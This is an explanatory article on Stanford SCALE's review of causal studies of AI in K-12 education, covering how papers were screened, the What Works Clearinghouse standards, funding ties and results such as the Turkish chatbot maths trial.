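# The Stanford SCALE review of causal evidence on AI in K-12 education

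## What the Stanford review is and what it found

The Stanford review of AI in K-12 education is an ongoing survey of research on how AI affects students and teachers. K-12 is the American term for schooling from kindergarten to grade 12, roughly ages 5 to 18. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues published the first edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, in March 2026. They sorted through 818 papers and kept 20 that offer strong causal evidence, meaning the study's design gives good reason to think the AI tool, and not something else, changed the results. None of the 20 tested a student-facing tool (one that learners themselves use) in a US K-12 school.

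The count of zero comes from the March edition and is out of date. On 10 November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues published an update that added 32 papers, for a total of 52. Five of the new papers study students in US K-12 settings, which is still very few. In a 2025 RAND survey that Barnard, Fesler and Loeb cite in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school.

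### Who made the review, and for whom

The review comes from Stanford's SCALE Initiative (Systems Change Advancing Learning and Equity). Susanna Loeb is SCALE's faculty director, according to the Stanford Accelerator for Learning's *Our work*. SCALE includes the AI Hub for Education, originally called the Generative AI for Education Hub. The Hub dates from January 2025, as Moon notes in *Q&A*, an interview with its managing director, Chris Agnew. At its launch, the Hub hoped to give school leaders easier access to evidence about what works, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Research Hub to Focus on AI for K-12 Education*.

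The Hub's main tool is the Research Repository, a searchable database of papers on AI in education. In January 2023, 28 papers existed that met its criteria. That number had grown to 818 by October 2025 and 1,686 by the end of June 2026. Few superintendents can read that many, so the review picks out the papers that can support a claim about cause and effect. The Hub's intended readers are superintendents and other K-12 leaders, unions and parent groups, technology companies, academic researchers and education leaders abroad.

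Lily Fesler, JP Martinez Claeys, Agnew and Loeb wrote the March review. It appeared on 11 March, according to *Understanding the Evidence Base on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), a notice on the German education portal Deutscher Bildungsserver. Seth Walker joined them as first author of the November update. They plan the next full edition for spring 2027.

The review team has ties to some of the research it covers. Loeb co-authored one of the 20 March papers, a trial of an AI assistant for tutors. Google.org helped fund the November update, and Google researchers ran or helped run at least three of the 52 studies. These ties don't look sinister in so small a field, and the team lists its funders openly, but they bear on whether the review can be treated as an independent audit.

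### What exactly the authors counted

Of the 20 papers in the March review, 14 concern students' use of AI and 8 concern use by educators, including tutors as well as classroom teachers. Two papers belong to both groups. In one of them, students chatted with an AI tutor while a human tutor checked each message before it went out.

Seven of the 14 student papers report experiments at universities, three in the United States and four in Germany. The other seven took place among high school students outside the US: two in the UK, two in Germany, one in Türkiye, one in Brazil, and one across Belgium and Spain. The 8 educator papers all come from K-12 settings, four of them American. Sorting each paper into one place only gives this picture of the March edition:

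| Where the study took place | Students used the tool | Only educators used the tool | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US universities | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Universities abroad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| US K-12 settings | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| K-12 settings abroad | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Of the 20 causal studies in the Stanford review, seven took place at universities and nine more took place in other countries. In the remaining four, teachers and tutors, rather than students, had the AI. The usual shorthand for the review can give the impression that all 20 studied American schoolchildren. Edtech Insiders, in *The Cognitive Debt Problem*, wrote of "20 causal studies on AI in K-12 education", and the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *AI is in nearly every classroom* has much the same wording.

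The March review found no sound causal studies of American students using AI tools themselves. American students did take part in some of the research. About 1,800 were in the tutoring trial alone, where researchers measured whether students learned more when their tutors had AI suggestions on screen.

Nor does 20 out of 818 mean that 798 papers tried to measure an effect and failed. Most of them described how people use AI, or built and tested software, and never set out to estimate an effect on learning. (A screening program and then human readers dealt with the rest.)

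The November update added 32 papers, 28 on students and 4 on educators, which brings the totals to 42 and 12, again with two papers in both. American papers on student use rose from 3 to 18. Most of the added American studies took place at universities or with adults recruited online, and only five of the 18 involve K-12 students. Another five American K-12 papers concern educators (four from March and one new), so ten of the 52 papers come from the setting that the review is meant to inform.

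A tool that helps in one country's schools may not suit another's, because curricula, teaching practices and classroom technology differ. Fesler and colleagues called the results from other countries "suggestive rather than definitive" for American schools.

The total of 52 combines two slightly different definitions of AI. The March review included nearly any application of AI or machine learning, such as programs that analyse recordings of lessons, but excluded the older rule-based tutoring systems. The November review included only generative AI, which writes new text or makes new images in response to a request.

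### How a study can show that a tool works

Suppose a school gives its sixth-graders an AI maths tutor in September, and by May their average test score has risen by eight points. They would have learned some maths in that time anyway, so measuring the tutor's effect requires knowing what they would have scored without it. Researchers can't observe that, so they use a comparison group of similar children who didn't have the tutor. If that group's scores rose by seven points, the tutor accounts for only about one of the eight.

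The hard part is making sure the groups being compared are similar. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) does this by assigning them at random. For example, a district with 40 sixth-grade classes draws lots to choose 20 that get the tutor, and the other 20 carry on as before. Enthusiastic teachers, noisy classrooms and strong pupils are then spread roughly equally across both groups, so the tutor most likely caused any clear gap between them in May.

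If a district has already given the tutor to every school that asked for it, researchers can't assign it at random, but they can run a quasi-experimental design (QED). They look for classes elsewhere with the same earlier scores and the same mix of pupils, and compare the two groups. Differences they didn't match can bias the comparison. For example, schools that ask for a new tool may have more energetic principals, which test scores don't record. The review accepts both RCTs and QEDs, but most of its studies are RCTs. About nine in ten of the March papers report one, as do 29 of the 32 that Walker and colleagues added.

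Once there is a fair comparison, the next thing to know is how big the gap is. Tests use different scales, so researchers convert the gap into an effect size:

effect size = (average score with the tool − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread within a group. If the classes with the tutor average 72, the classes without it average 70, and the SD is 10, the effect is 0.20 SD. If scores follow the usual bell curve, that moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's programme for judging education research, calls this percentile gain the "improvement index" (*Glossary of terms*, 2024). The same effect produces a smaller percentile gain near the top or bottom of the range, where fewer students have similar scores. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of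 Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) gives the example of a 0.23 SD effect, which lifts a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th but from the 10th only to the 15th.

The imaginary maths tutor's effect of 0.20 SD is large by the standard Kraft proposes for education. As the National Education Policy Center summarises it, Kraft's scale treats anything under 0.05 SD as small, 0.05 to 0.20 as medium and 0.20 or more as large, at least for causal studies with test scores as the outcome. The same effect is small by the rule of thumb that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s, which puts "medium" at 0.5 and "large" at 0.8. Kraft thinks those thresholds mislead in education, because Cohen took them from a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. Programmes in real schools have much smaller effects, averaging 0.06 SD across 141 trials that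 two public funders in the US and the UK had paid for.

The result could also be due to luck. A result is statistically significant when a gap that large would seldom turn up by chance if the tool did nothing; the usual cut-off is five times in a hundred. With 25 students in each group, luck alone would produce the same two-point gap, or a wider one, about half the time, so the result is not significant. With 1,000 students in each group, it would do so less than once in 10,000 tries, so the result is significant. The effect is 0.20 SD in both cases. Significance depends heavily on the number of students, and as Kraft warns, it doesn't show whether an effect is big enough to matter.

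People more often make the opposite mistake of reading "no significant difference" in a small study as evidence of no effect. A group of 25 would need a gap of nearly six points, almost three times what Kraft counts as large, to pass the significance cut-off, so a small study can easily miss a worthwhile effect or a harmful one. The review includes many small studies. Samples in the November additions range from 20 programming students to nearly 29,000 undergraduates in an online economics course, and a null result from the smaller study is much weaker evidence of no effect than one from the larger.

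Many of the papers are also preprints, which researchers post publicly before other experts have checked them for a journal. A district that buys a reading tutor because of a preprint may later find that the journal version reports a smaller effect. The Stanford team includes preprints because journals are slow and AI tools change quickly, and at least two of its researchers read each paper behind the key findings. Walker and colleagues mark eight of the 52 papers as peer-reviewed. That is an undercount, since their reference list gives journals for at least two of the unmarked papers, but preprints are still a large part of the evidence.

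### What the authors concluded

Most of the review's conclusions about students depend on the distinction between how well they do while they have the AI tool (assisted performance) and how well they do after they lose access to it (unassisted performance). A student might solve nine out of ten equations on her homework with a chatbot, then six out of ten in a closed-book exam the following week. If classmates who practised from the textbook also get six, the chatbot improved her homework, but she learned no more algebra than she would have from the textbook. If they get seven, she learned less than she would have from the textbook.

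An employer might care mostly about how well people perform with the tool. But schools mostly want to know what stays with the student, and a study that only looks at work done with the tool cannot measure that. Fesler and colleagues offer two explanations for why performance with the tool and lasting learning can differ. Students may be learning to operate the tool instead of learning the subject, or they may learn the subject in a form they cannot use once the setting changes.

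The March review found that AI tools generally improve students' performance while students have access to them, but that the effects are mixed once the tools are taken away. AI makes work feel easier and more pleasant, but it sometimes reduces deeper thinking. Tools that guide students with hints and steps look more promising than general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which will simply give the answer. The findings on educators are more positive. Teachers spend less time preparing lessons with no detectable loss of quality, automated feedback and live suggestions can improve teaching and student results, and less experienced and lower-rated tutors seem to benefit most.

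Some of these findings had changed by November. Walker and colleagues now put more weight on what students use AI for. Having it explain new material looks better for learning than having it produce the work, though neither reliably improves results. They also report that educational AI tools do not always beat general-purpose chatbots. This reverses their position in March, when they singled out the difference between the two kinds of tool as likely to hold across countries because they thought it reflected how people think, not where they go to school. The time savings for educators stand, but there is new evidence that teachers' use of AI can lower their students' motivation.

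Press coverage made the update sound gloomier than it is. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, opened by saying that most AI tools don't help students learn. The results Walker and colleagues list are mixed. Students learned more in a good number of studies, in schools as well as universities, but in others they learned no more than with ordinary materials, and in some they learned less.

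## How more than 800 papers were reduced to 20

The Stanford team narrowed down the 818 papers in the March review by tagging each one's design, running two automated checks and then having people read what was left. The first step removed most of the papers. The later decisions about which remaining trials were sound are harder for outsiders to check, and the process can exclude a good study at several points.

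### How a paper gets into the repository

At each update, the Hub's software searches arXiv, a free online archive of preprints, for new papers that contain the word "education" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Stanford staff and users of the repository can also submit papers, but Fesler and colleagues report that 87% of the collection in October 2025 came from the arXiv search.

A large language model (LLM), the type of program that runs ChatGPT, then scores the fractions paper from 1 to 10 for its relevance to the use of AI in US K-12 education. A researcher confirms or changes the score, and the paper enters the repository if its final score is at least 8. Nobody judges the quality of the research during this step. Studies set in universities or other countries can also enter if they look useful to the Hub's readers, which is why the review includes experiments on German undergraduates.

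The model also tags each paper by what the AI is for, who uses it, the students' age group, the goal and the study's design. The design tag matters most here, because only RCTs and QEDs go forward to the review. In October 2025, 46% of the papers were descriptive and another 46% were technical, such as tests of whether a program can mark short answers. Only 8% were RCTs and 5% were QEDs. (A paper can have several tags, so the shares don't add up to 100%.)

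The repository has since narrowed its subject to generative AI and now excludes broader machine-learning research. Its public search page, Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository*, showed 1,754 entries in November 2026.

### How many papers survived each step

In March, 103 of the 818 papers were RCTs or QEDs. The model put those 103 through two screens. To pass the first, a paper had to meet four yes-or-no criteria: it gave enough information to be judged, its participants fit K-12 education, its tool did too, and it measured at least one outcome that matters to schools, such as test scores, behaviour or teaching practice. Ninety-three papers passed.

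In the second screen, the model rated each study's methods from 1 to 3 on several dimensions, such as whether the two groups were similar at the start. A study failed if it got a 1 on any of them, and 61 papers passed. Both screens covered the same 103 papers, so between 51 and 61 must have passed both, though Fesler and colleagues don't give the exact number. Researchers focused on those papers, but could also consider others, and kept 20.

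The November update used much the same process, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash as the screening model. Walker and colleagues describe only the screen for study method. They also asked several language models to search for causal papers missing from the repository. While preparing the update, they found 16 papers that had not been screened and sent them straight to human reviewers, which is why the update counts 201 RCTs and QEDs although the model screened only 185.

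| Step | March review | November update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers considered | 818 | 868 |
| RCTs or QEDs | 103 (13% of papers) | 201 (23% of papers) |
| Passed the relevance and completeness screen | 93 of 103 (90%) | No separate screen described |
| Passed the method screen | 61 of 103 (59%) | 81 of 185 (44%) |
| Read by researchers | Number not given | 97 (81 plus 16 unscreened) |
| Kept | 20 | 32 |
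| Kept, as a share of RCTs and QEDs | 19% | 16% |
| Kept, as a share of all papers | 2.4% | 3.7% |

The share of papers that try to measure an effect nearly doubled between the review's two editions. A slightly smaller share of those papers passed the screening, so the number included grew from 20 to 52 because there were more such papers, not because the standards were easier.

In November, researchers rejected 65 of the 97 papers they read, and at least 49 of those 65 had already passed the automated screen. Passing that screen is therefore weak evidence that a study is sound.

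### What the eight ratings measure

Both editions base their ratings on the What Works Clearinghouse's (WWC, 2022) *Procedures and Standards Handbook*. They use version 5.0, which is still current according to the WWC's *Handbooks & Reviewer Resources*. The handbook gives a study one of three ratings: it meets the standards without reservations, meets them with reservations, or does not meet them. An RCT can get the top rating, but a QED can get the middle one at best.

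The Stanford team turned the handbook's rules into eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rule asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The test measures what it is supposed to measure | A "reading comprehension" test that only times how fast children read aloud |
| Outcome reliability | The test gives consistent scores | An essay mark on which two graders seldom agree |
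| Outcome alignment | The test doesn't favour one group | A vocabulary test full of words that only the AI tool taught |
| Consistent data collection | Researchers collect results the same way in both groups | Dropout figures from the programme's records for one group and from school records for the other |
| Confounding factors | Nothing except the tool lines up completely with one group | One teacher has all the AI classes and another has all the ordinary ones |
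| Assignment to conditions | Chance decides who gets the tool, and the analysis respects the draw | The researchers drop students who hardly used the tool |
| Compositional change | The groups don't change much after the draw | Many more students leave one group than the other |
| Baseline equivalence | The groups start from similar levels | One group starts more than 0.25 SD ahead |

The WWC sets numerical minimums for reliability. A test's internal consistency, which measures how closely students' results on its different questions are related, should be at least 0.60 on a scale that runs up to 1. If students take the test twice, the two sets of scores should correlate at 0.40 or more, and if two people mark the same work, their marks should correlate at 0.50 or more. State tests, attendance records and grade averages are exempt because the WWC presumes they are reliable.

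The rule on confounding screens out a common weakness in small school studies. Suppose Ms Reed teaches two classes with an AI tutor and Mr Cole teaches two without it. If her students learn more, the cause could be the tutor or Ms Reed, and no statistical method can separate the two effects. If each of them teaches one class with the tutor and one without, this problem doesn't arise. The same rule excludes studies that only test one group before and after it gets a tool.

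Random assignment can also go wrong after students are assigned. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns students to use an AI tutor, then removes those who opened it fewer than ten times. The remaining students are probably more motivated than average, while the comparison group still includes its less motivated students. The WWC calls this a compromised RCT and judges it as a QED.

### Two trials, one of which fails

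Attrition is the loss of participants between random assignment and the final measurement, and it is the main part of compositional change in the ratings. The WWC uses a statistical model to combine overall attrition (the share of all participants who are missing at the end) and differential attrition (the gap between the two groups' rates). It counts attrition as high if the missing students could have shifted the result by 0.05 SD or more. A trial with high attrition can't get the top rating, and to get the middle one it usually has to address starting differences between the students who remain in each group.

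The limits for those starting differences apply to all QEDs and to many RCTs with high attrition. A gap of up to 0.05 SD is fine. If the gap is between 0.05 and 0.25 SD, the researchers have to adjust for it in their analysis. If it is above 0.25 SD, the study fails even with statistical adjustment, according to the What Works Clearinghouse's FAQ.

A district might offer an after-school AI maths tutor to 1,000 students chosen by lottery from 2,000 applicants. If 60 students in the tutor group and 50 in the comparison group miss the final test in May, overall attrition is 5.5% and the gap between the groups is one percentage point. That is low attrition, so the trial can get the top rating if it meets the other rules.

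Now suppose that 300 students in the tutor group drop out, against 100 in the comparison group. Overall attrition is 20% and the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points, which is high. The remaining students had average pretest scores of 53 in the tutor group and 50 in the comparison group, with an SD of 10. The groups are therefore 0.30 SD apart, and the trial does not meet the standards. The pretest gap probably arose because weaker students gave up on the tutor, which would make the tutor group look better in May even if nobody had learned anything from it. If the pretest gap had been only two points, or 0.20 SD, the trial could still have met the standards with reservations after an adjustment.

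The WWC is more lenient when students use a tool in ordinary lessons, because they are less likely to leave the study for reasons related to the tool. If such a trial randomised individual students and then lost many of them, adjusting for starting scores can be enough. When researchers randomise whole classes, though, newcomers can also distort the result, because a parent who hears about the AI class may get a child moved into it.

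### What the screening model got wrong

Fesler and colleagues had to switch off two of the eight dimensions in March, compositional change and outcome reliability, because the model's ratings on them didn't match the quality of the papers. Its errors tended to be too harsh. Many papers don't report dropouts for each group or the reliability of their tests, and the model may have treated missing information as a failure. The March edition therefore had no automated check on attrition, one of the main ways a randomised trial can go wrong, and human readers had to catch it.

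The November update lists all eight dimensions again and mentions no exclusions. If the two harsh dimensions counted this time, that would help explain why the pass rate for method fell from 59% to 44%. The model and the mix of papers may also have contributed.

Under the pass rule, one such error can exclude a sound study, because a single 1 on any dimension fails a paper. Fesler and colleagues describe this rule as a way to be conservative about exclusions, and it is lenient in one respect, since a study can get a mediocre 2 on every dimension and still pass. But each extra dimension adds another chance to reject a sound study by mistake. If the model wrongly gave a sound study a 1 on any given dimension 5% of the time, and these mistakes were independent, it would reject 26% of sound studies with six dimensions and 34% with eight. Neither edition reports an error rate, so the true one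 could be lower or higher.

In March, researchers could still look at papers that had failed screening. In November the model failed 104 of the 185 papers it screened, and only the passing ones now go to researchers. Walker and colleagues, who describe this procedure, acknowledge that the model may reject a relevant causal study before anyone sees it. The March team compared the model's tags with human coding and found reasonable agreement, but the comparison covered descriptive matters such as age group and study design. A similar check on rejected papers would take fairly little work. If researchers read a random 30 of the 104 and found three sound studies, there would probably be about ten in all.

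### Papers the search never finds

Even before screening starts, a paper that refers only to "a chatbot" or "a large language model" can also be missed, because the search requires the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search also favours recent work, because researchers now use "AI" for things they used to call by other names.

The reliance on arXiv is a bigger problem. Computer scientists post there routinely, but economists often use working-paper series, and firms that evaluate school products may put their reports on ERIC, the US government's database of education research. Although 87% of the March repository came from arXiv, Fesler and colleagues cite an arXiv preprint for only 7 of the 20 causal papers. The rest are in journals, conference proceedings and working-paper series, or on the websites of research institutes and companies. In November the figure is 14 of 32. Some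 of the other papers may also have had arXiv versions, but the search seems weakest for the kind of study the reviewers most want. Only one of the five new studies of US K-12 students is cited as an arXiv preprint.

Foreign trials are harder to get into the repository because papers qualify by a score that measures their relevance to American schools. Both editions could also miss some papers, because the March edition used the repository as it stood in October 2025, while the November edition considered papers published from October 2025 onwards. For example, neither would have included a trial published in 2024 but added to the repository in December 2025.

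### A test case from Ghana

It is hard to tell why a study is missing from the 52. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024), one of the missing studies, tested Rori, an AI maths tutor that students use through WhatsApp. Rori has more than 500 short lessons and gives students who get stuck a hint, then a worked solution. The trial took place in 11 Ghanaian schools run by Rising Academies, the network that built Rori. The researchers randomly assigned five schools to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, and six to carry on as usual. Students took the same 35-question maths test in February and August 2023. Those with Rori improved by 5.13 points and the others by 2.12, an effect of 0.36 SD.

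The design fits the review's rules fairly well. Schools were randomly assigned, and each group had several, so no single school could explain the result. The test covered general numeracy and algebra. It followed the same international maths framework as Rori's lessons, which may have helped the Rori group a little, but any school would want to teach these skills.

Attrition is the trial's weak point. In the Rori schools, 100 of the 336 students who took the first test (30%) missed the second, compared with 60 of 301 (20%) in the other schools. The WWC would probably count this attrition as high, because a quarter of all the students were lost and the two groups' rates differed by ten percentage points. The trial's rating would then depend on how similar the remaining students had been at the start. The two groups' starting averages were 20.29 and 20.20, a difference of about 0.01 SD, which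 is far inside the limit.

The Rori paper gives no reliability figure for its test. It also reports inconsistent starting scores, with a table giving an average of about 20.2 for the finishers in each group and the text giving 22.26 for all finishers together. The significance test treats 477 students as independent cases although only 11 schools were randomly assigned, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The Rori students also got an extra hour of maths practice a week, so the trial can't show whether an hour with a workbook would have helped as much.

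Even so, Rori would probably qualify "with reservations" under the Stanford team's criteria, as long as the researchers could resolve the question of starting scores and show that the test was reliable, though this is less certain than the headline result suggests. The repository includes the Rori paper, *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, but neither edition lists the rejected papers. The paper may have arrived too late for the March edition, or the model or a researcher may have rejected it.

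Rori is well known to people who follow this research. Lin's *Balancing the Equation*, part of a series about findings from the Stanford repository, opens with a Ghanaian student using it. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a proposed full-scale randomised trial of Rori in Ghana, which may provide a stronger test. J-PAL is a research centre that specialises in trials of anti-poverty programmes.

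### What "strong causal evidence" leaves open

The review borrows the WWC's rules, but its label is not a WWC rating. The WWC only reviews studies in which most participants are in the United States or another wealthy country where English is the main language, such as the UK or Canada. Ten of the first 20 papers come from Germany, Türkiye, Brazil, South Korea, Belgium and Spain, so the WWC would not have reviewed them, however good they were. Stanford's decision to include them makes sense because there are so few American studies.

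A study can also get the label with very few participants. The WWC has no minimum sample for reviewing a study, and the Stanford team doesn't set one either. In the November tables, Jain and colleagues tested a planning tool on 20 programming students, Gardella and colleagues compared an AI coding assistant with human partners among 22 programmers, and Chen and colleagues gave a coding task to 24 Canadian undergraduates. In groups of ten or twelve, one or two strong students can change the average.

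The review doesn't count a short duration against a study either. In the March edition, Degen and Asanov had trainee teachers talk to a chatbot for five minutes, and Stadler and colleagues gave university students 20 minutes to research a scientific question. Both papers carry the same label as the trial by Ferman and colleagues in Brazil, which ran for a school year with about 19,000 students in 178 schools. A superintendent choosing a tool for a whole year can learn much more from the Brazilian trial.

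Some of the papers don't measure learning. Degen and Asanov asked participants how well a chatbot had supported their critical thinking, and found that one built to ask questions got better ratings than a plain one. They didn't test whether participants thought more critically. Islam and colleagues, in the November set, measured how credible students found an AI tool. These studies meet the review's rules because a well-run trial can show what causes an opinion just as it can show what causes a test score, but a school can't use them to judge whether students will learn more.

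Even a study that tests learning properly may use a test that comes with the product. Students who do better on an app's own quizzes may not do better on a state exam. The What Works Clearinghouse doesn't consider a test independent if the tool's developer made it, and for some outcomes it doesn't treat results from such tests as main findings. Fesler and colleagues acknowledge that many of the interventions they reviewed relied on learning measures inside the software.

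### How many of the first 20 tested generative AI

Most people who read about a review of AI in schools in 2026 will think of tools like ChatGPT. The March edition had a wider definition, and three of its 20 papers date from 2018 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Going by the descriptions in the review, five of the 20 tested tools that are not generative:

- Ferman and colleagues (2021) used software that scored and commented on essays.
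- Kim and colleagues (2021) gave home tutors weekly progress reports on their students.
- Holstein and colleagues (2018) gave teachers smart glasses that showed which students were struggling.
- Demszky and colleagues, in two papers from 2023 and 2025, used programs that analysed recorded lessons and sent teachers feedback.

Another 14 clearly tested generative AI. The remaining paper, by Zhao and colleagues, tested an automatic grader for mathematical proofs, and its description doesn't show whether the grader used generative AI. So 14 or 15 of the first 20 papers are about generative AI, and 46 or 47 of the full 52.

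The older tools are concentrated among the papers on educators, accounting for five of the eight in the March edition. The other three tested generative AI: one studied lesson planning with ChatGPT in England, and two studied tutors who received suggested messages. The March conclusion that AI feedback on teaching and student progress improves instruction is based entirely on studies of older technology. The conclusion may still be correct, and a generative tool might do the same job better, but these studies did not test one.

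Among the 14 student papers, only the Brazilian essay trial clearly used non-generative AI. It is also the only study Fesler and colleagues cite as showing that students did better on a later exam taken without the AI. Without it, the March evidence on unassisted performance looks less mixed and more negative.

### Who paid for the review and whose trials it includes

The Walton Family Foundation and the Overdeck Family Foundation funded both editions. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also funded the November update. Overdeck sponsored the article series in which Lin wrote about Rori, so it funds both the review and some of the journalism about the repository.

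Google has a direct interest in some of the results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in the March edition by Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, tested Google's teaching model, LearnLM, with 165 students in five UK secondary schools. Eedi runs the maths platform where the tutoring took place. The human tutors who checked LearnLM's messages approved 76.4% of them with at most one or two characters changed. Two of the November papers also test Google products: one used Gemini's Guided Learning in Sierra Leone, and the other compared an interactive study tool called Learn Your Way with a digital textbook. Google.org therefore helped pay for an update that included trials of Google products, and a Google model did the first screening. However, the March edition had accepted the UK trial before Google.org became a funder, which suggests that the funding did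 not buy a place on the list.

Susanna Loeb's trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI assistant for tutors, has five authors, three of whom worked on the March review. Loeb co-wrote the review, Ana Trindade Ribeiro contributed to it and Carly Robinson was one of its reviewers. The review's finding that AI support most helps weaker and less experienced tutors rests on this trial alone. With 900 tutors, the trial is among the larger studies in the review, and nothing suggests that it was included out of favouritism. A fourth author, Dora Demszky of Stanford, also co-wrote the two papers on feedback from recorded lessons, so Stanford researchers co-wrote three of the four American K-12 papers in the March review.

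Two people read each paper. The other main safeguard is that one researcher drafts a finding, a second verifies it and two more review it. In November, reviewers also filled in a standard questionnaire for each paper and marked the paper "include", "exclude" or "needs additional review". Two more people read every paper marked for additional review. Neither edition mentions a rule against researchers judging their own work or a close colleague's. Walker and colleagues link to the questionnaire and to a running list of the causal papers. Outsiders can use these to check the included studies, but they would also need a list of the rejected papers, with reasons, to judge whether the team treated its own and its funders' trials like everyone else's.

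## What the experiments found when students used AI

The Stanford review's clearest warning comes from a trial in Türkiye, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 high school students practised maths with a plain chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints, or no AI. Both chatbots raised practice scores, but students who had used the plain one then did worse in a closed-book exam than those who had practised without AI. Since then, some university experiments have found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. The results probably differ partly because of how students used the tool, which most of the researchers left up to them.

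### The Turkish trial

PNAS published the study in 2025. An earlier version, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes its design. In autumn 2023 the researchers ran four 90-minute sessions for about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, covering about 15% of the term's maths. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, and students then worked through practice problems. Next they took an exam without books or laptops, and each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Their practice and exam scores both counted towards their final grades.

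The groups differed only in what they could use during practice. Some classes had their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same window and model but also had the teachers' correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and never the full solution.

| What students had during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
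|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

(The chatbot rows add each tool's estimated effect to the textbook group's average.)

The 17% drop that people often quote from this trial is the relative difference between scores of 32.1 and 26.7 out of 100. Because scores were low, the absolute difference is 5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD, which is still a sizeable loss by Kraft's standards for education.

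Students who used GPT Tutor avoided the loss. They scored more than twice as high in practice as the textbook group but no better in the exam. The margin of error runs from about three points worse to two points better, so GPT Tutor may have had a modest effect in either direction.

GPT Base seems to have harmed students' learning by letting them skip the work rather than by teaching them wrong methods. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But if wrong methods were the problem, students should have done worst on the exam problems that matched the ones GPT Base tended to get wrong, and Bastani and colleagues found no sign of that. During practice, its arithmetic errors also lowered students' scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although high school students should be able to catch bad arithmetic.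 This suggests they were copying answers without reading them closely. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but students could still copy their answers.

In one practice problem, students had to find the equation of a line through a given point, parallel to another line. A student with a textbook has to remember that parallel lines have the same slope, then work out the slope. A student with GPT Base can paste in the question and copy the equation. The instructions for GPT Tutor were to start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

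Working out the slope is an example of what the psychologists Bjork and Bjork call a desirable difficulty, a challenge that lowers scores during practice but helps people remember more later. Fesler and colleagues use the idea to explain why students may prefer tools that teach them less. It fits the Turkish results well, since the students with GPT Base scored higher during practice but learned less from it.

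Students took the exam right after practicing, so the trial measured what they learned from one session, and they might have remembered more or less by the end of term. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and was told to withhold them, so the trial can't show which difference protected the students.

### When students had AI produce their work

In other experiments, students could hand over whole assignments. Barcaui (2025) asked 85 business undergraduates in Brazil to prepare a presentation about AI, some with ChatGPT and some with ordinary study materials, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The students who had used ChatGPT scored lower, according to Walker and colleagues. But they had spent 3.2 hours preparing, against 5.8 hours for the others, and students who study for less time will probably know less, whatever they study with. This makes the result hard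 to compare with experiments in which everyone studied for equally long, though the difference in study time may not matter to a teacher, since saving time is a big part of why students use ChatGPT.

Stadler and colleagues (2024) had 91 German university students research a scientific question with either ChatGPT or Google and then write recommendations. Both groups had 20 minutes. The students who used ChatGPT found the task less mentally demanding, but their reasoning and arguments were weaker.

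Psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory offers an explanation. People can only hold a few things in mind at once, so effort spent on one part of a task isn't available for another. Some of that effort is wasted, such as opening ten web pages to find one definition, but some of it is how people learn, such as working out why two sources disagree. ChatGPT can remove both kinds by giving the student a single answer. Stadler's experiment only looked at the recommendations students wrote that day, though, so it is evidence of poorer work and doesn't directly show that they learned less.

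In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), 55 people, mostly students, wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Afterwards, 83% of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. The ChatGPT users also showed less brain activity while writing. The study is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Its three groups averaged about 18 people each, and it is still a preprint. It isn't surprising that people can't quote sentences they didn't write, or that their brains are less active when they write less. Neither result shows lasting harm, but the study does support the narrower claim that people remember little of an essay if a chatbot did much of the writing.

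The programming experiments are more mixed. In the Canadian study, beginners who had ChatGPT write complete programs did well on the task but often couldn't explain the code. The study had only 24 undergraduates, so it is very weak evidence. Lehmann and colleagues (2025) studied university students learning Python in Germany and the Netherlands. Walker and colleagues report that there was no overall effect on learning, because students with ChatGPT got through more topics but understood them less well. The gap widened between students who started with little knowledge and the rest.

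### When students used AI to study

The best evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help students learn comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), a randomized trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write a 500-word essay on it, either with or without access to AI. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

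Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 SD higher. About a third of them never opened the ChatGPT account they were given, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger.

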